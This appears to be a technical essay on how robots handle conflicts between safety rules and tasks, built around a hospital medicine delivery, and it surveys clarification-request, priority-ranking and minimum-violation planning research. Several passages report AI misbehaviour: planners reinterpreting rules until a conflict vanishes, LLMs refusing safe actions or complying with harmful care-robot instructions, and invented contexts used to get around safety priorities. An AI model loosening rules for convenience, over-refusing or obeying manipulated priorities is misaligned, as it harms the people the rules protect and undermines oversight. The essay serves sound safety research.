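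Suppose the hospital's written rule is "no deliveries to the quiet ward after ten", and a language model translated it into S2, "never enter the quiet ward after 22:00". The medicine is going to a different ward, and Route C only passes through the quiet one.

| Reading of S2 | Route A (4 min) | Route B (14 min) | Route C (7 min) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter after 22:00 | Breaks S1 | 4 min late | Breaks S2 | Conflict |
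| No deliveries there after 22:00 | Breaks S1 | 4 min late | Meets everything | No conflict |

No route works under both readings, so the robot should ask. On an evening with dry floors, Route A would satisfy both, and the robot could ask later. Route C has 3 minutes to spare, so the robot can wait that long for an answer and still deliver on time. If it waits the full 3 minutes and learns that robots must stay out, Route B gets the medicine there at minute 17 instead of minute 14.

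The robot should put this question to whoever is responsible for the quiet ward. The nurse who wants the medicine didn't write the rule, and she has a reason to prefer the narrow reading.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a similar procedure. For each reading of a request, the software copies the robot's model of the world, simulates the action, and records why the reading fails if it does. If every reading fails, the robot explains why. If only one passes, the robot states its assumption and acts, and if several pass, it asks about only those. In the paper's example, someone says "get the vase" when there is a plastic vase and a fragile one that the robot may not fetch. The robot says it assumes the plastic vase is meant and goes to get it.

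Running the check before asking also keeps the robot from implying that it considers a forbidden action permissible. Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos in which a person tells a robot to steal a cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether the person means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it can't steal either. People who saw the robot ask were more likely to think that it considered the theft permissible, and they also rated the theft as more permissible themselves. The evidence was weaker for the effect on people's own views, where the data were about 19 times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't, compared with almost 13,000 times for their beliefs about the robot. The study used scripted videos of an obvious crime, so the effect may be smaller for something like a wet-floor rule.

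The number of readings can grow quickly. If three phrases in an instruction each have two readings, there are eight combinations, and Jackson and Williams note that "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands. In such cases, they suggest asking about the unclear words or offering two or three likely readings.

### Choosing a reading because it is convenient

The main danger is that a system will choose a reading because it makes the task feasible. Suppose a request really conflicts with the rules, and each wrong reading that a language model suggests has an independent 10% chance of making the conflict disappear. A system that tries one wrong reading will miss the conflict 10% of the time, and a system that tries up to ten will miss it 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time. A planner that keeps rephrasing the problem until something works is running this kind of search, even if nobody designed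 it to.

One defence is to fix the list of readings before planning starts. A language model would write the readings and use the instruction's words and their context to estimate how likely each one is, without access to the routes or the planner's results. The planner would then test those readings, and the software would not add more after a failure.

If people review translations only when a task fails, nearly all their corrections will make the rules more permissive. They will loosen a rule that is too broad after it blocks a delivery, but a rule that is too narrow causes no failure that would prompt a review. For example, if the software translates "after ten" as "from 22:00 to midnight", the robot can drive through the quiet ward at 1 a.m. and the planner will report no conflict.

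Checking every formula before the robot starts can catch errors in both directions. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one.

### Reading requests charitably and rules strictly

A reasonable default is to read task requirements charitably and safety rules strictly. One reason to read requirements charitably is that the nurse knows the hospital and usually asks for things that are possible. If her words fit a possible and an impossible reading equally well, and she makes possible requests nine times as often as impossible ones, there is a 90% chance she meant the possible one.

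The same reasoning doesn't work for S2. Its author didn't know when writing it that someone would mop a corridor tonight, so the broad reading is no less likely to be what the author meant just because it blocks this delivery.

Misreading a rule can also have worse consequences than misreading a request. A user who gets the wrong cup can correct the mistake, but a misread rule may lead the robot to wake or injure someone who had no part in the conversation.

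Jackson and Williams defend assuming good faith in requests on the grounds that their software has already checked the assumed action against the forbidden ones. A charitable guess therefore can't lead the robot to accept a request known to be forbidden. This argument depends on the rules staying fixed. If the software can reinterpret the rules along with the request, it can relax the check that was supposed to make assuming good faith safe.

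Assuming that the user meant the permitted reading of a request can also be wrong. The user may have meant a third vase that the robot can't see. If a request has dozens of forbidden readings and only one permitted reading, Jackson and Williams doubt that the robot should assume the permitted one. They suggest asking for confirmation first when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

Strictness helps less when the rule is mistranslated. If S2 was only meant to stop deliveries to the ward, a strict reading makes the medicine 4 minutes late and protects nobody. Sometimes a mistake is evident from the rule's effects. If a fire door had to be closed at every moment, nobody could use it, and whoever wrote the rule knew that people walk through the door. A reading that blocks all normal work is probably wrong, but one that blocks a single delivery on an unusual night may be right.

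It isn't always clear which reading of an instruction is stricter. "Secure the fire door" could mean bolting it shut or hooking it open. The robot can't do both, and either could be dangerous, so a person has to decide.

It therefore makes sense for the robot to follow the strict reading temporarily, while the person responsible for the rule checks the translation. A correction then applies to every later delivery, whereas a question about "the cup" may come up again tomorrow.

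### KnowNo and the decision to ask

A robot also needs a way to decide when it is uncertain enough to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which lets a designer choose a success rate and makes the robot ask often enough to reach it.

In KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. These confidences can be misleading, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options containing the right one with a chosen probability.

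For example, suppose the designer has 19 past scenarios with known right answers and wants 80% success. For each scenario, the software computes an error score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in position 20 × 0.8 = 16. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. The score of a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions in the ranking, so the robot keeps the right answer at least 16 times out of 20.

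A user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts.

Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios for calibration. Labeling them took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step ones. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate language model, because a worse model leads to more questions. In a kitchen task with an 85% target, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L. With GPT-3.5, it reached the same planning success rate but asked for help in 86% of cases.

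The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, the robot carries out its chosen steps successfully, and the person answers truthfully and correctly.

In 50 trials of a sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a later system that lets an uncertain robot ask other robots as well as users.

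KnowNo measures doubt about the next action, not whether the instructions conflict. If the model is confident in a plan that breaks a rule, the robot doesn't ask for help. An 85% success target also allows up to 15% of tasks to fail, and because the guarantee treats all failures alike, those could include putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

### CLARA and AmbiK

CLARA tries to separate unclear commands from impossible ones. It runs the language model 15 times, varying the examples in the prompt and the order of the objects, and measures how much the proposed actions differ. If they differ a lot, it prompts the model to judge whether the robot can do the task. If the answer is yes, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous, and the robot should ask a question. Otherwise, it treats the command as infeasible.

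CLARA classified 71% of commands correctly on a dataset of about 5,200, using the best of three language models. In real handover tests, it got 16 of 18 right (89%). The models date from 2023. "Infeasible" mostly meant that the robot lacked a skill, as when someone asks a cooking robot to clean.

CLARA can miss conflicts because it checks feasibility only if the model's answers vary. The nurse's request is clear, so the model might propose Route A all 15 times. CLARA would then classify the command as clear even though Route A breaks S1.

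*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such methods ask at the right times. Its dataset pairs clear and ambiguous versions of 1,000 kitchen tasks, such as "a ceramic mug" and "a mug" when there are several mugs. In 42% of pairs, the missing detail is a personal preference, and the robot should always ask. In 42.5%, common sense should settle it, and in the other 15.5%, it concerns safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave.

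In a test of KnowNo, two other conformal methods and two simple baselines, most methods asked for help either almost every time or almost never, whether or not the task was ambiguous. Prompting the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually did better than the conformal methods at including the intended action among the candidate actions. KnowNo had done well on its own dataset, but those tasks had one step and only three or four objects.

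The tests used models no newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring counts a question about a safety detail as a mistake, although Ivanova and colleagues accept that obvious questions are less of a nuisance when safety is involved. A hospital would probably want a score that penalizes such questions less when a robot may be about to break a safety rule.

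### Newer results and the cost of questions

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of text questions, found that language models often notice ambiguity without asking about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier research in which software agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

But making a model ask more questions can also lower its accuracy. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models answered ambiguous text questions in conversation with a simulated user. With no special strategy, they got 63.5% right, and the average conversation length was 1.9. A strategy built around clarifying questions cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but accuracy fell to 59.8% and the average length rose to 4.2. Many of the clarifying questions were repetitive or irrelevant. A more selective strategy reached 64.7% accuracy with an average length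 of 2.1. Robots may have more to gain from asking, since a wrong movement can be harder to undo than a wrong answer.

Some newer robot systems try to ask better questions. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot that offers a short list of possible meanings, limited to things the robot can do and places it knows. The system in *OntoPlan* (2026) most often responded to infeasible tasks by asking for clarification or an alternative, but there were only ten such tasks. In the navigation benchmark from *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), 41 of the 206 instructions are ambiguous, such as "Go to the chair", and the correct response is to ask for clarification.

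Applying conformal prediction to the translation step reduces questions to the user the most. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an LTL formula one symbol at a time. At each step, the software samples a language model several times and keeps the answers that appear often enough. If more than one remains, it keeps only those that a second model also supports. It asks the user only if there is still a choice to make. Adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. In one test, 99% of translations were correct with a user help rate of 0.378%.

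This approach could reduce false conflicts, but a hospital has many rules. If each translation has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 of a robot's rules are translated correctly is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If the first model consistently turns "no deliveries" into "never enter", only one option remains and the system asks nobody. Expert review is still useful for safety rules, which are few and rarely change.

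The user may also be unable to answer the planner's question. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) describes cases in which the planner asked a sensible question, such as which of two keyboards the user meant, and a simulated user replied "don't know". After three rounds, the planner picked an object arbitrarily. In another case, it refused a task it could have done. The system built by Rana and colleagues also must produce a plan when it reaches its limit on rounds of reasoning, even if it is still unsure.

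An arbitrary choice is a bad way to interpret a safety rule, though it may be acceptable for keyboards. If nobody answers the question about the quiet ward within 3 minutes, the robot should keep the strict reading of S2. All three routes then fail, and the robot has to treat the conflict as real.

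## Deciding in advance which requirements give way

Once the robot has to treat the conflict as real, logic alone can't determine the route. Somebody has to decide whether to drop S1, S2 or T. If nobody decides beforehand, the choice may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the rules.

### Strict orders

The split into hard and soft requirements is the simplest ranking. The designer doesn't have to compare S1 with S2, but if several requirements are soft, the split doesn't rank them against each other. If S2 and T are both soft, Routes B and C are both acceptable, and the planner needs another criterion to choose between them.

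A strict order gives every requirement its own rank. Researchers call it lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. The planner compares plans on the first requirement and uses the next one only to break a tie. If the order is K, S1, S2, T, every plan keeps K, so the planner rejects Route A because it breaks S1, then Route C because it breaks S2. Route B and waiting both miss the deadline, but Route B misses it by 4 minutes and waiting by 24, so the robot takes Route B.

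Each route breaks only one requirement, so the choice depends on which requirement ranks last. The robot takes Route C if S2 is last and Route A if S1 is last. The designer also makes the strong claim that no gain on a lower requirement can make up for any loss on a higher one. For example, if S1 ranks above T, the robot will arrive a day late to avoid spending one second on a wet floor.

Tůmová and colleagues reward the planner for each requirement it meets and look for the plan with the highest total reward. They note that this produces a strict order if the reward for requirement i of n is 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. For the four delivery requirements, the rewards are 8, 4, 2 and 1.

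| Plan | K (8) | S1 (4) | S2 (2) | T (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Route B | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Route C | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Wait, then Route A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 14 |

The method works because each reward is larger than the sum of all later rewards. Reward i is 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and the rewards after it add up to 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ − 1.

But Route B and waiting tie at 14, because a missed deadline scores zero whether the robot is 4 minutes late or 24. The planner has to count minutes to separate them, and powers of two then no longer guarantee a strict order. If it deducts 4 points for each minute on the wet floor and 1 for each minute of delay, Routes A and B both lose 4 points, and one more minute of delay on Route B would send the robot across the wet floor.

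### Weights

A designer may want that kind of trade, and numerical weights allow it. The planner multiplies the size of each violation by a weight and chooses the plan with the lowest total. Suppose the weights are 10 for each minute on the wet floor, 2 for each minute in the quiet ward and 1 for each minute of delay. Route A totals 10, Route B totals 4 and Route C totals 6, so the robot takes Route B. If the medicine is urgent and the weight for delay is 5, Route B totals 20 and the robot goes through the quiet ward.

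To set weights, the designer has to decide how bad each violation is relative to the others. In this example, one minute on the wet floor is as bad as ten minutes of delay. Weights also imply that enough of a minor harm can outweigh a serious one, which many people would reject if the serious harm were an injury.

Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues combine the two methods in *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (2020), sorting rules into strict levels and using weights only within a level. They mostly measure a violation by its duration, but they count a forbidden transition as 1 regardless of time, so a designer can minimise the number of lane changes. Travel time has the lowest priority. In the hospital, S1 and S2 could share a level above T. The robot could then trade minutes on the wet floor against minutes in the quiet ward, but it could never trade either for speed.

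### Rulebooks

Sometimes a designer has no good reason to put one requirement above another. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way of ordering requirements that can leave such pairs unranked in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed it at the company nuTonomy for self-driving cars.

In their definition, a rule r is a function that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, a ranking that allows ties and unranked pairs. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

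for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

For every rule on which x does worse than y, x must do better on a more important rule. If the rulebook ranks every rule in a single line, this becomes the lexicographic order.

Suppose the hospital ranks S1 and S2 above T but not against each other. Route B is worse than Route A on T but better on S1, which outranks T, so Route B ranks above Route A. It ranks above Route C for the same reason. Routes A and C remain unranked against each other, which doesn't matter while Route B is open. If the hospital moves T to the top for an urgent drug, Route B ranks below both of the others, and the rulebook doesn't determine whether the robot should cross the wet floor or the quiet ward.

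Developers have to fill such gaps before a planner can use the rulebook. They can add a priority between two rules, merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, or add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that these steps never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore set the top of the ranking and let manufacturers complete the rest.

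Rulebooks also don't represent infeasibility. They rank outcomes, so the car picks the least bad one even when all of them are terrible. A hospital that used a rulebook for its robot would have to include staying in place as one of the outcomes, or the robot would always move.

### Does safety always beat the task?

The policy "safety always beats the task" leads to a sensible choice for the delivery, Route B, but it can't resolve a conflict between two safety rules, such as the one facing the car in front of the ambulance. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite another such pair from Singapore's official driving guides: leave a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and never cross a double white line. If someone has parked badly in a narrow lane, a car can't pass without breaking one of these rules.

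The ranking of safety rules can change what a robot does when it can't satisfy them all. Censi and colleagues describe a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. Braking at its limit of 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. If the planner treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks higher, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault.

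The policy also does badly when the risk is small and the task is urgent. Suppose the medicine treats a severe allergic reaction, a minute on the wet floor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, and arriving 4 minutes late has a 1 in 100 chance of seriously harming the patient. A robot that ranks S1 above T then takes a risk 100 times as large as the one it avoids. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it strictly obeys "a robot may not injure a human being".

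One reply is that the deadline protects a person here, so it should be a safety rule. The hospital could adopt a standing rule that emergency medicine arrives within 10 minutes, and rank it above S1 and S2. This keeps the order fixed, but it gives anyone in a hurry a reason to call their delivery an emergency, so the hospital has to control who may use the word.

Some tasks exist only for safety. Suppose a cleaner asks the robot to put a warning sign in the middle of the mopped corridor. S1, which is meant to prevent falls, keeps the robot off the wet floor, so the sign never goes up. People then walk through the unmarked corridor for 30 minutes and are more likely to fall.

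The policy ranks requirements by where they came from, but a request can protect someone, and a standing rule can protect very little in a particular situation. The policy is still a good default, because most requests are ordinary and most safety rules exist for a reason, but a designer has to look for the exceptions beforehand.

### The argument over fixed priorities

Fixed priorities make a robot predictable. Staff who know that S1 and S2 outrank T can predict that the robot will take Route B. With the first set of weights above, they would also need to know the travel times, because three more minutes of delay on Route B would raise its weighted total to 7 and send the robot through the quiet ward. A strict order also makes accidents easier to investigate, since anyone can compare the chosen route with the list of priorities.

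A nurse with a persuasive story can't change a fixed list either. This matters more now that language models interpret requests. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) represents a model's priorities as a graph that can shift with context and can contain cycles. Someone who wants to get around a safety measure can invent a context that shifts the priorities in their favor. A cycle also prevents the model from choosing consistently. If a model puts S1 above S2, S2 above T, and T above S1, it ranks Route C above Route A, Route B above Route C, and Route A above Route B, so whichever route it picks, it ranks another higher.

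The main objection to a fixed order is that it ignores context and the size of a violation. In a live test by Sermanet and colleagues, a model applying written rules flagged cutting a banana because it classified the banana as a fragile item. A strict order that ranks staying off wet floors above finishing on time would likewise make a robot delay its task by a day to avoid one second on a wet floor.

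Designers can soften this by building a tolerance into the rule. If S1 allows 10 seconds on a wet floor, a brief crossing no longer counts as a violation. But avoiding an 11-second crossing still takes priority over avoiding any delay, however long, so the tolerance only moves the sharp boundary. Designers can also write exceptions for situations such as emergencies and warning signs. Each exception prevents a bad result, but a list of 50 is hard to audit and gives people more to argue about.

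For a hospital, the best compromise is probably a few strict priority levels with weights within each level. The weights account for differences in size where the stakes are similar, and the levels stop many small conveniences from outweighing an injury. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) benchmarked language models that direct a humanoid robot and found behaviour ranging from refusing safe actions to breaking safety rules outright. It suggests a related division, with fixed monitors for hard limits and language models for judgements that depend on context.

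### Who sets the ranking

Law and standards are the obvious source for the highest priorities. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* bases its five safety rules on ISO 10218-2:2025, an international standard for industrial robots. But listing rules doesn't rank them, as the two Singapore driving rules show. Censi and colleagues argue that nations, rather than engineers, should set priorities on safety and liability through informed public debate.

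Engineers often decide in advance which requirements give way. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts three traffic rules in a strict order, with collision avoidance first, a rule that prevents dangerous overtaking second and traffic flow last. Few people would object to that order, but larger sets of rules are harder to rank. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. With 12 groups, a committee would have 66 pairs to compare, few enough to discuss one by one, instead of the 19,900 pairs that 200 separate rules would form. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open to debate.

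A site operator can know local needs that neither a regulator nor a manufacturer can, such as how much the patients in the quiet ward need their sleep. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a factory may want its robots to freeze whenever people are nearby, while a hospital may need robots to keep working around them.

### Learning a ranking from people's choices

People often find it hard to state how much a rule matters to them, but they can usually choose between two routes. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) estimates the weights from such choices.

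Their 31 participants first drew 10 to 38 traffic rules each on the map of a simulated factory, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The software computed routes that followed all of them. It then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes, with the travel times and the rules that each route would break. Each pair contained the best route so far and a new alternative.

The software models each person as minimising travel time plus a penalty for every broken rule, so each choice narrows the range of possible penalties. Suppose a hospital manager prefers Route C, which takes 7 minutes with 3 of them in the quiet ward, to Route B, which takes 14 and breaks no rules. If w is her penalty for each minute in the ward, then 7 + 3w ≤ 14, so w is at most about 2.3 minutes. If she also prefers Route B to Route A, which takes 4 minutes with 1 of them on the wet floor, her penalty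 for a minute on the wet floor is at least 14 − 4 = 10 minutes. These two answers are enough to show that she minds a minute on the wet floor more than a minute in the ward.

All but one participant accepted at least one alternative. Participants chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons and rejected the original route at least once for 62% of the tasks they saw. Before these choices, their rules made the average task take 1.81 times as long as it would with no rules. Afterwards, it took 1.55 times as long. Participants who had drawn more rules were more likely to accept alternatives.

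These results show that people draw rules without realising how much those rules slow the robot. They don't show that people would relax real safety rules, because participants knew that the robot would avoid obstacles anyway, and the method isn't meant for mandatory rules. The software also looked for tasks where the alternative would save the most time, so people might accept fewer alternatives in other tasks. Four participants gave answers that didn't fit any set of fixed penalties. Others complained that they had to choose between two bad routes, or rejected a route because of one serious violation, although they would have accepted the minor violation that came with it.

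Another problem in a hospital is that a manager who picks routes on a screen saves time, while the patients in the quiet ward lose sleep and have no say. Learned weights suit conveniences like preferred corridors better. Censi and colleagues likewise allow learning lower in the ranking but keep safety rules at the top.

### Rankings from language models

Language models can also write the rules. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had models suggest possible hazards from pictures of ordinary homes and offices, write rules against them and combine the rules into a "constitution". Another process searched for a situation in which a rule gave a bad result, amended the rule and repeated the search. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro various constitutions and measured how often its judgements of whether an instruction was undesirable matched people's. In a second, adversarial test, they prompted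 the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the gain over Asimov's Three Laws came from the adversarial test. In normal use, the difference was under three percentage points. The winning constitution was almost 300,000 characters long, far too long for a hospital committee to review properly. A 32-rule version with about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%.

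Agreement about single instructions is also weak evidence of agreement about priorities. One generated constitution puts other people's safety above the robot's own goals but leaves most of its rules unranked. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting conflicts between amended rules to future work. *RobotValues* (2026) comes closer to testing priorities. It shows models household scenes in which each possible action favours a different human value, and examines which values their choices favour by default and whether instructions can change that.

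People don't always agree with each other either. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) asked people which object a robot should choose when a norm pointed to one of them. People picked only the expected object in 31.1% to 64.7% of responses, depending on the norm. Agreement was relatively low for norms about cleaning up hazards first. A model that perfectly matched one person's ranking could still disagree with many other people.

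Many models don't reliably put safety above an instruction. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated care robot. The models complied with 54.4% of them on average, but the rate varied widely by model, from 6.3% to 98.1%.

The order of the text can also affect priorities. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that when two constraints in an instruction conflict, language models are more likely to follow the later one. If a hospital lists S1 first and the nurse's deadline comes at the end of the prompt, the model may favor the deadline even though nobody intended it to. The hospital can test for this by swapping the two and checking whether the robot still chooses Route B.

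## Computing the plan that violates the least

A ranking defines which plans are better, but the planner still has to find the best one among all the movements the robot could make. The delivery has few enough routes to compare by hand, but a robot with 20 requirements and a map of a whole hospital needs an algorithm.

The obvious method is to search, for each subset of the requirements, for a plan that satisfies it, and keep the most valuable subset for which a plan exists. With n requirements, this takes up to 2ⁿ searches, while the method that Tůmová and colleagues published in 2013 takes one search.

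### One search instead of 2ⁿ

The method takes a map of places and the moves between them, a list of requirements in LTL, and a reward for each requirement. It finds the plan with the highest total reward.

The software first builds an automaton for each requirement. The automaton for S1 needs only one state, where it stays as long as the robot keeps off wet floors. It has no transition for a step onto a wet floor, so a normal planner would discard any plan that includes one. This software adds a trap state instead. If the robot drives onto a wet floor, the automaton enters the trap state and the plan can no longer satisfy S1, but the rest of the plan continues. LTL has no clock, but if each step lasts a minute, T becomes "at the ward now, or after one step, or after two", and so on up to ten.

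The software then combines these automata into one. Each state of the combined automaton records the progress on every requirement and the current layer. The layers are ordered, with a base layer and one layer for each requirement. A run earns a requirement's reward when it enters that requirement's layer, but it can leave only by meeting the requirement's acceptance condition. It then moves to a later layer or returns to the base. The planner can give up a requirement by skipping its layer and losing the reward.

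Suppose the rewards are 4 for S1, 2 for S2 and 1 for T. On Route B, the robot reaches the ward late and stays there, so its plan ends in a loop that repeats forever. In each round, the run can enter S1's layer for 4 points, enter S2's for 2 and return to the base. If it entered T's layer, it could never leave, because the deadline has passed. A run is successful only if it keeps returning to the base, so the best successful run skips T and earns 6.

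Next, the software combines this automaton with the map, as in ordinary LTL planning. Among the lassos that loop through the base layer, it picks the one whose loop earns the most reward in a single round. Finding the most rewarding path through a graph is generally hard because paths can contain cycles. But within a round, rewards come only from moves to a later layer. Those moves can't form a cycle, so the software can process the layers in order. The running time grows roughly as P log P, where P is the size of the combined graph.

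P can still be very large because it grows exponentially with the total length of the formulas. The single search saves work because it doesn't need a separate automaton for every subset. For ten requirements of the form "eventually visit this room", each with one operator, the worst-case bounds given by Tůmová and colleagues allow the combined automaton up to 2¹⁰ × 11 = 11,264 states. The automata for all the separate searches would have up to 2 × 10 × 3⁹ = 393,660 states in total, about 35 times as many.

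The single search can lose its advantage when the rules are prohibitions, as most safety rules are. Without a trap state, an automaton for ten prohibitions needs only one state, because the planner can delete the forbidden places from the map. The 1,024 separate searches then cover at most 1,024 copies of the map in total. The combined automaton needs a trap for every rule, so the single search may cover up to 11,264 copies. Tůmová and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that their method helps more when more of the requirements have automata that need no trap.

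The method was tested on a simulated rescue mission with two drones and a ground vehicle. The mission was to bring three captured units back to base without losing a vehicle, which was impossible. Each rescue earned 10 points and each surviving vehicle earned 1, so losing all three vehicles would forfeit fewer points than leaving one unit behind. The planner rescued two units and sacrificed one drone. This is the right plan for those rewards, but the example doesn't test whether the rewards are sensible.

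### Scoring the delivery

The same rewards can be applied to every plan for the delivery. The table omits K because every plan satisfies it. D is an added requirement, "deliver eventually", with no deadline.

| Plan | S1=4, S2=2, T=1 | S1=8, S2=4, D=2, T=1 | S1=5, S2=2, T=4 | Minutes of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Route B | 6 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Route C | 5 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
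| Wait, then Route A | 6 | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Stand still | 6 | 12 | 7 | No limit |

With the first set of rewards, Route B scores the same as standing still. Once the robot has missed the deadline, delivering the medicine does not improve its score. The planner could therefore leave the robot in the pharmacy all night, and no other plan would score higher.

This is a mistake in the specification. The nurse asked for the medicine within 10 minutes, but anyone would understand that she still wants it after 14. The formula for T combines "bring the medicine" and "be quick" into one requirement that is either met or missed. Adding D separates them, and Route B then beats standing still 14 to 12.

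D ranks below S2, so standing still also beats Route C by 12 to 11. If Route B were closed and the floor stayed wet, the robot would leave the medicine undelivered to avoid waking the patients in the quiet ward. Somebody should decide whether the hospital wants that before choosing the numbers.

The third set of rewards doesn't impose a strict priority order. S1 has the largest single reward, but T and S2 together are worth 6, which is more than S1. Route C has the highest total, 9, because the requirement it breaks is worth the least.

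Adding D doesn't break the tie between Route B and waiting for the floor to dry, because the algorithm still doesn't measure lateness. It also gives a second on the wet floor the same penalty as an hour there, because staying on the floor adds no penalty once the robot is in the trap state.

Counting minutes of violation fixes this, but adding them up without weights leads to a bad choice. Route A has 1 minute of violation, Route C has 3 and Route B has 4, so the planner sends the robot across the wet floor. The total counts a minute of delay the same as a minute of risking someone's fall. It also depends on the units. If the software measured lateness in hours and the other violations in minutes, Route B would score 0.07 and the planner would choose it.

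### Measuring violations in continuous motion

A map of places and moves is a crude model of a vehicle, because a vehicle has a turning radius and can take infinitely many paths between two points. *Algorithms for minimum-violation planning with formal specifications*, by Reyes Castro, Tůmová and colleagues, presents two formulations. The first adds up rewards on a discrete map, as above. The second plans continuous motion, puts the requirements in strict priority order, and measures how much a plan violates each one.

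*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presents the continuous version. It defines a trip's "level of unsafety" as the length of the shortest cut that would leave the rest of the trip obeying the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight. On Route A, cutting out the minute on the wet floor is enough, so with a weight of 1 the score is 1. The planner then compares plans by strict priority level and uses travel time to break ties.

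Suppose S1 is on the first level and S2 on the second.

| Plan | S1 | S2 | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Route B | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Route C | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Wait, then Route A | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Route B now ranks first, ahead of waiting, because 14 minutes is less than 34. The table omits standing still because this method considers only plans that reach the goal.

Because this formulation requires the robot to reach the ward, S1 and S2 only affect how it gets there. If Route B were closed and the floor stayed wet all night, the planner would send the robot along Route C, through the quiet ward, even for a routine delivery. If Route C were closed too, it would send the robot across the wet floor. The rewards with D would have kept the robot where it was in both cases. The two formulations therefore differ on whether a robot may break a safety rule to complete an ordinary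 task, and a designer who chooses one for its speed or accuracy is also deciding that question. The planner by Reyes Castro and colleagues still rejects any path that hits an obstacle.

The software finds paths by randomly sampling positions. For each new position, it calculates the violation and travel time of every connection from nearby positions and keeps the best one. It then reroutes the paths to neighbouring positions through the new one wherever this improves them. As the number of samples grows, the result converges to the best path with probability 1.

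A vehicle can't wait for infinitely many samples, so it has to act on the best path found so far. If it stops planning too soon, that path may break a rule unnecessarily. In one simulation, a car had rules against driving on the sidewalk, crossing a solid centre line, driving in the wrong direction and crossing a dotted line. An early solution crossed the solid line twice, while a later one crossed it only once. In another simulation, the score for the lowest-priority rules fell from 28.3 to 1.6 once the planner found a much longer route.

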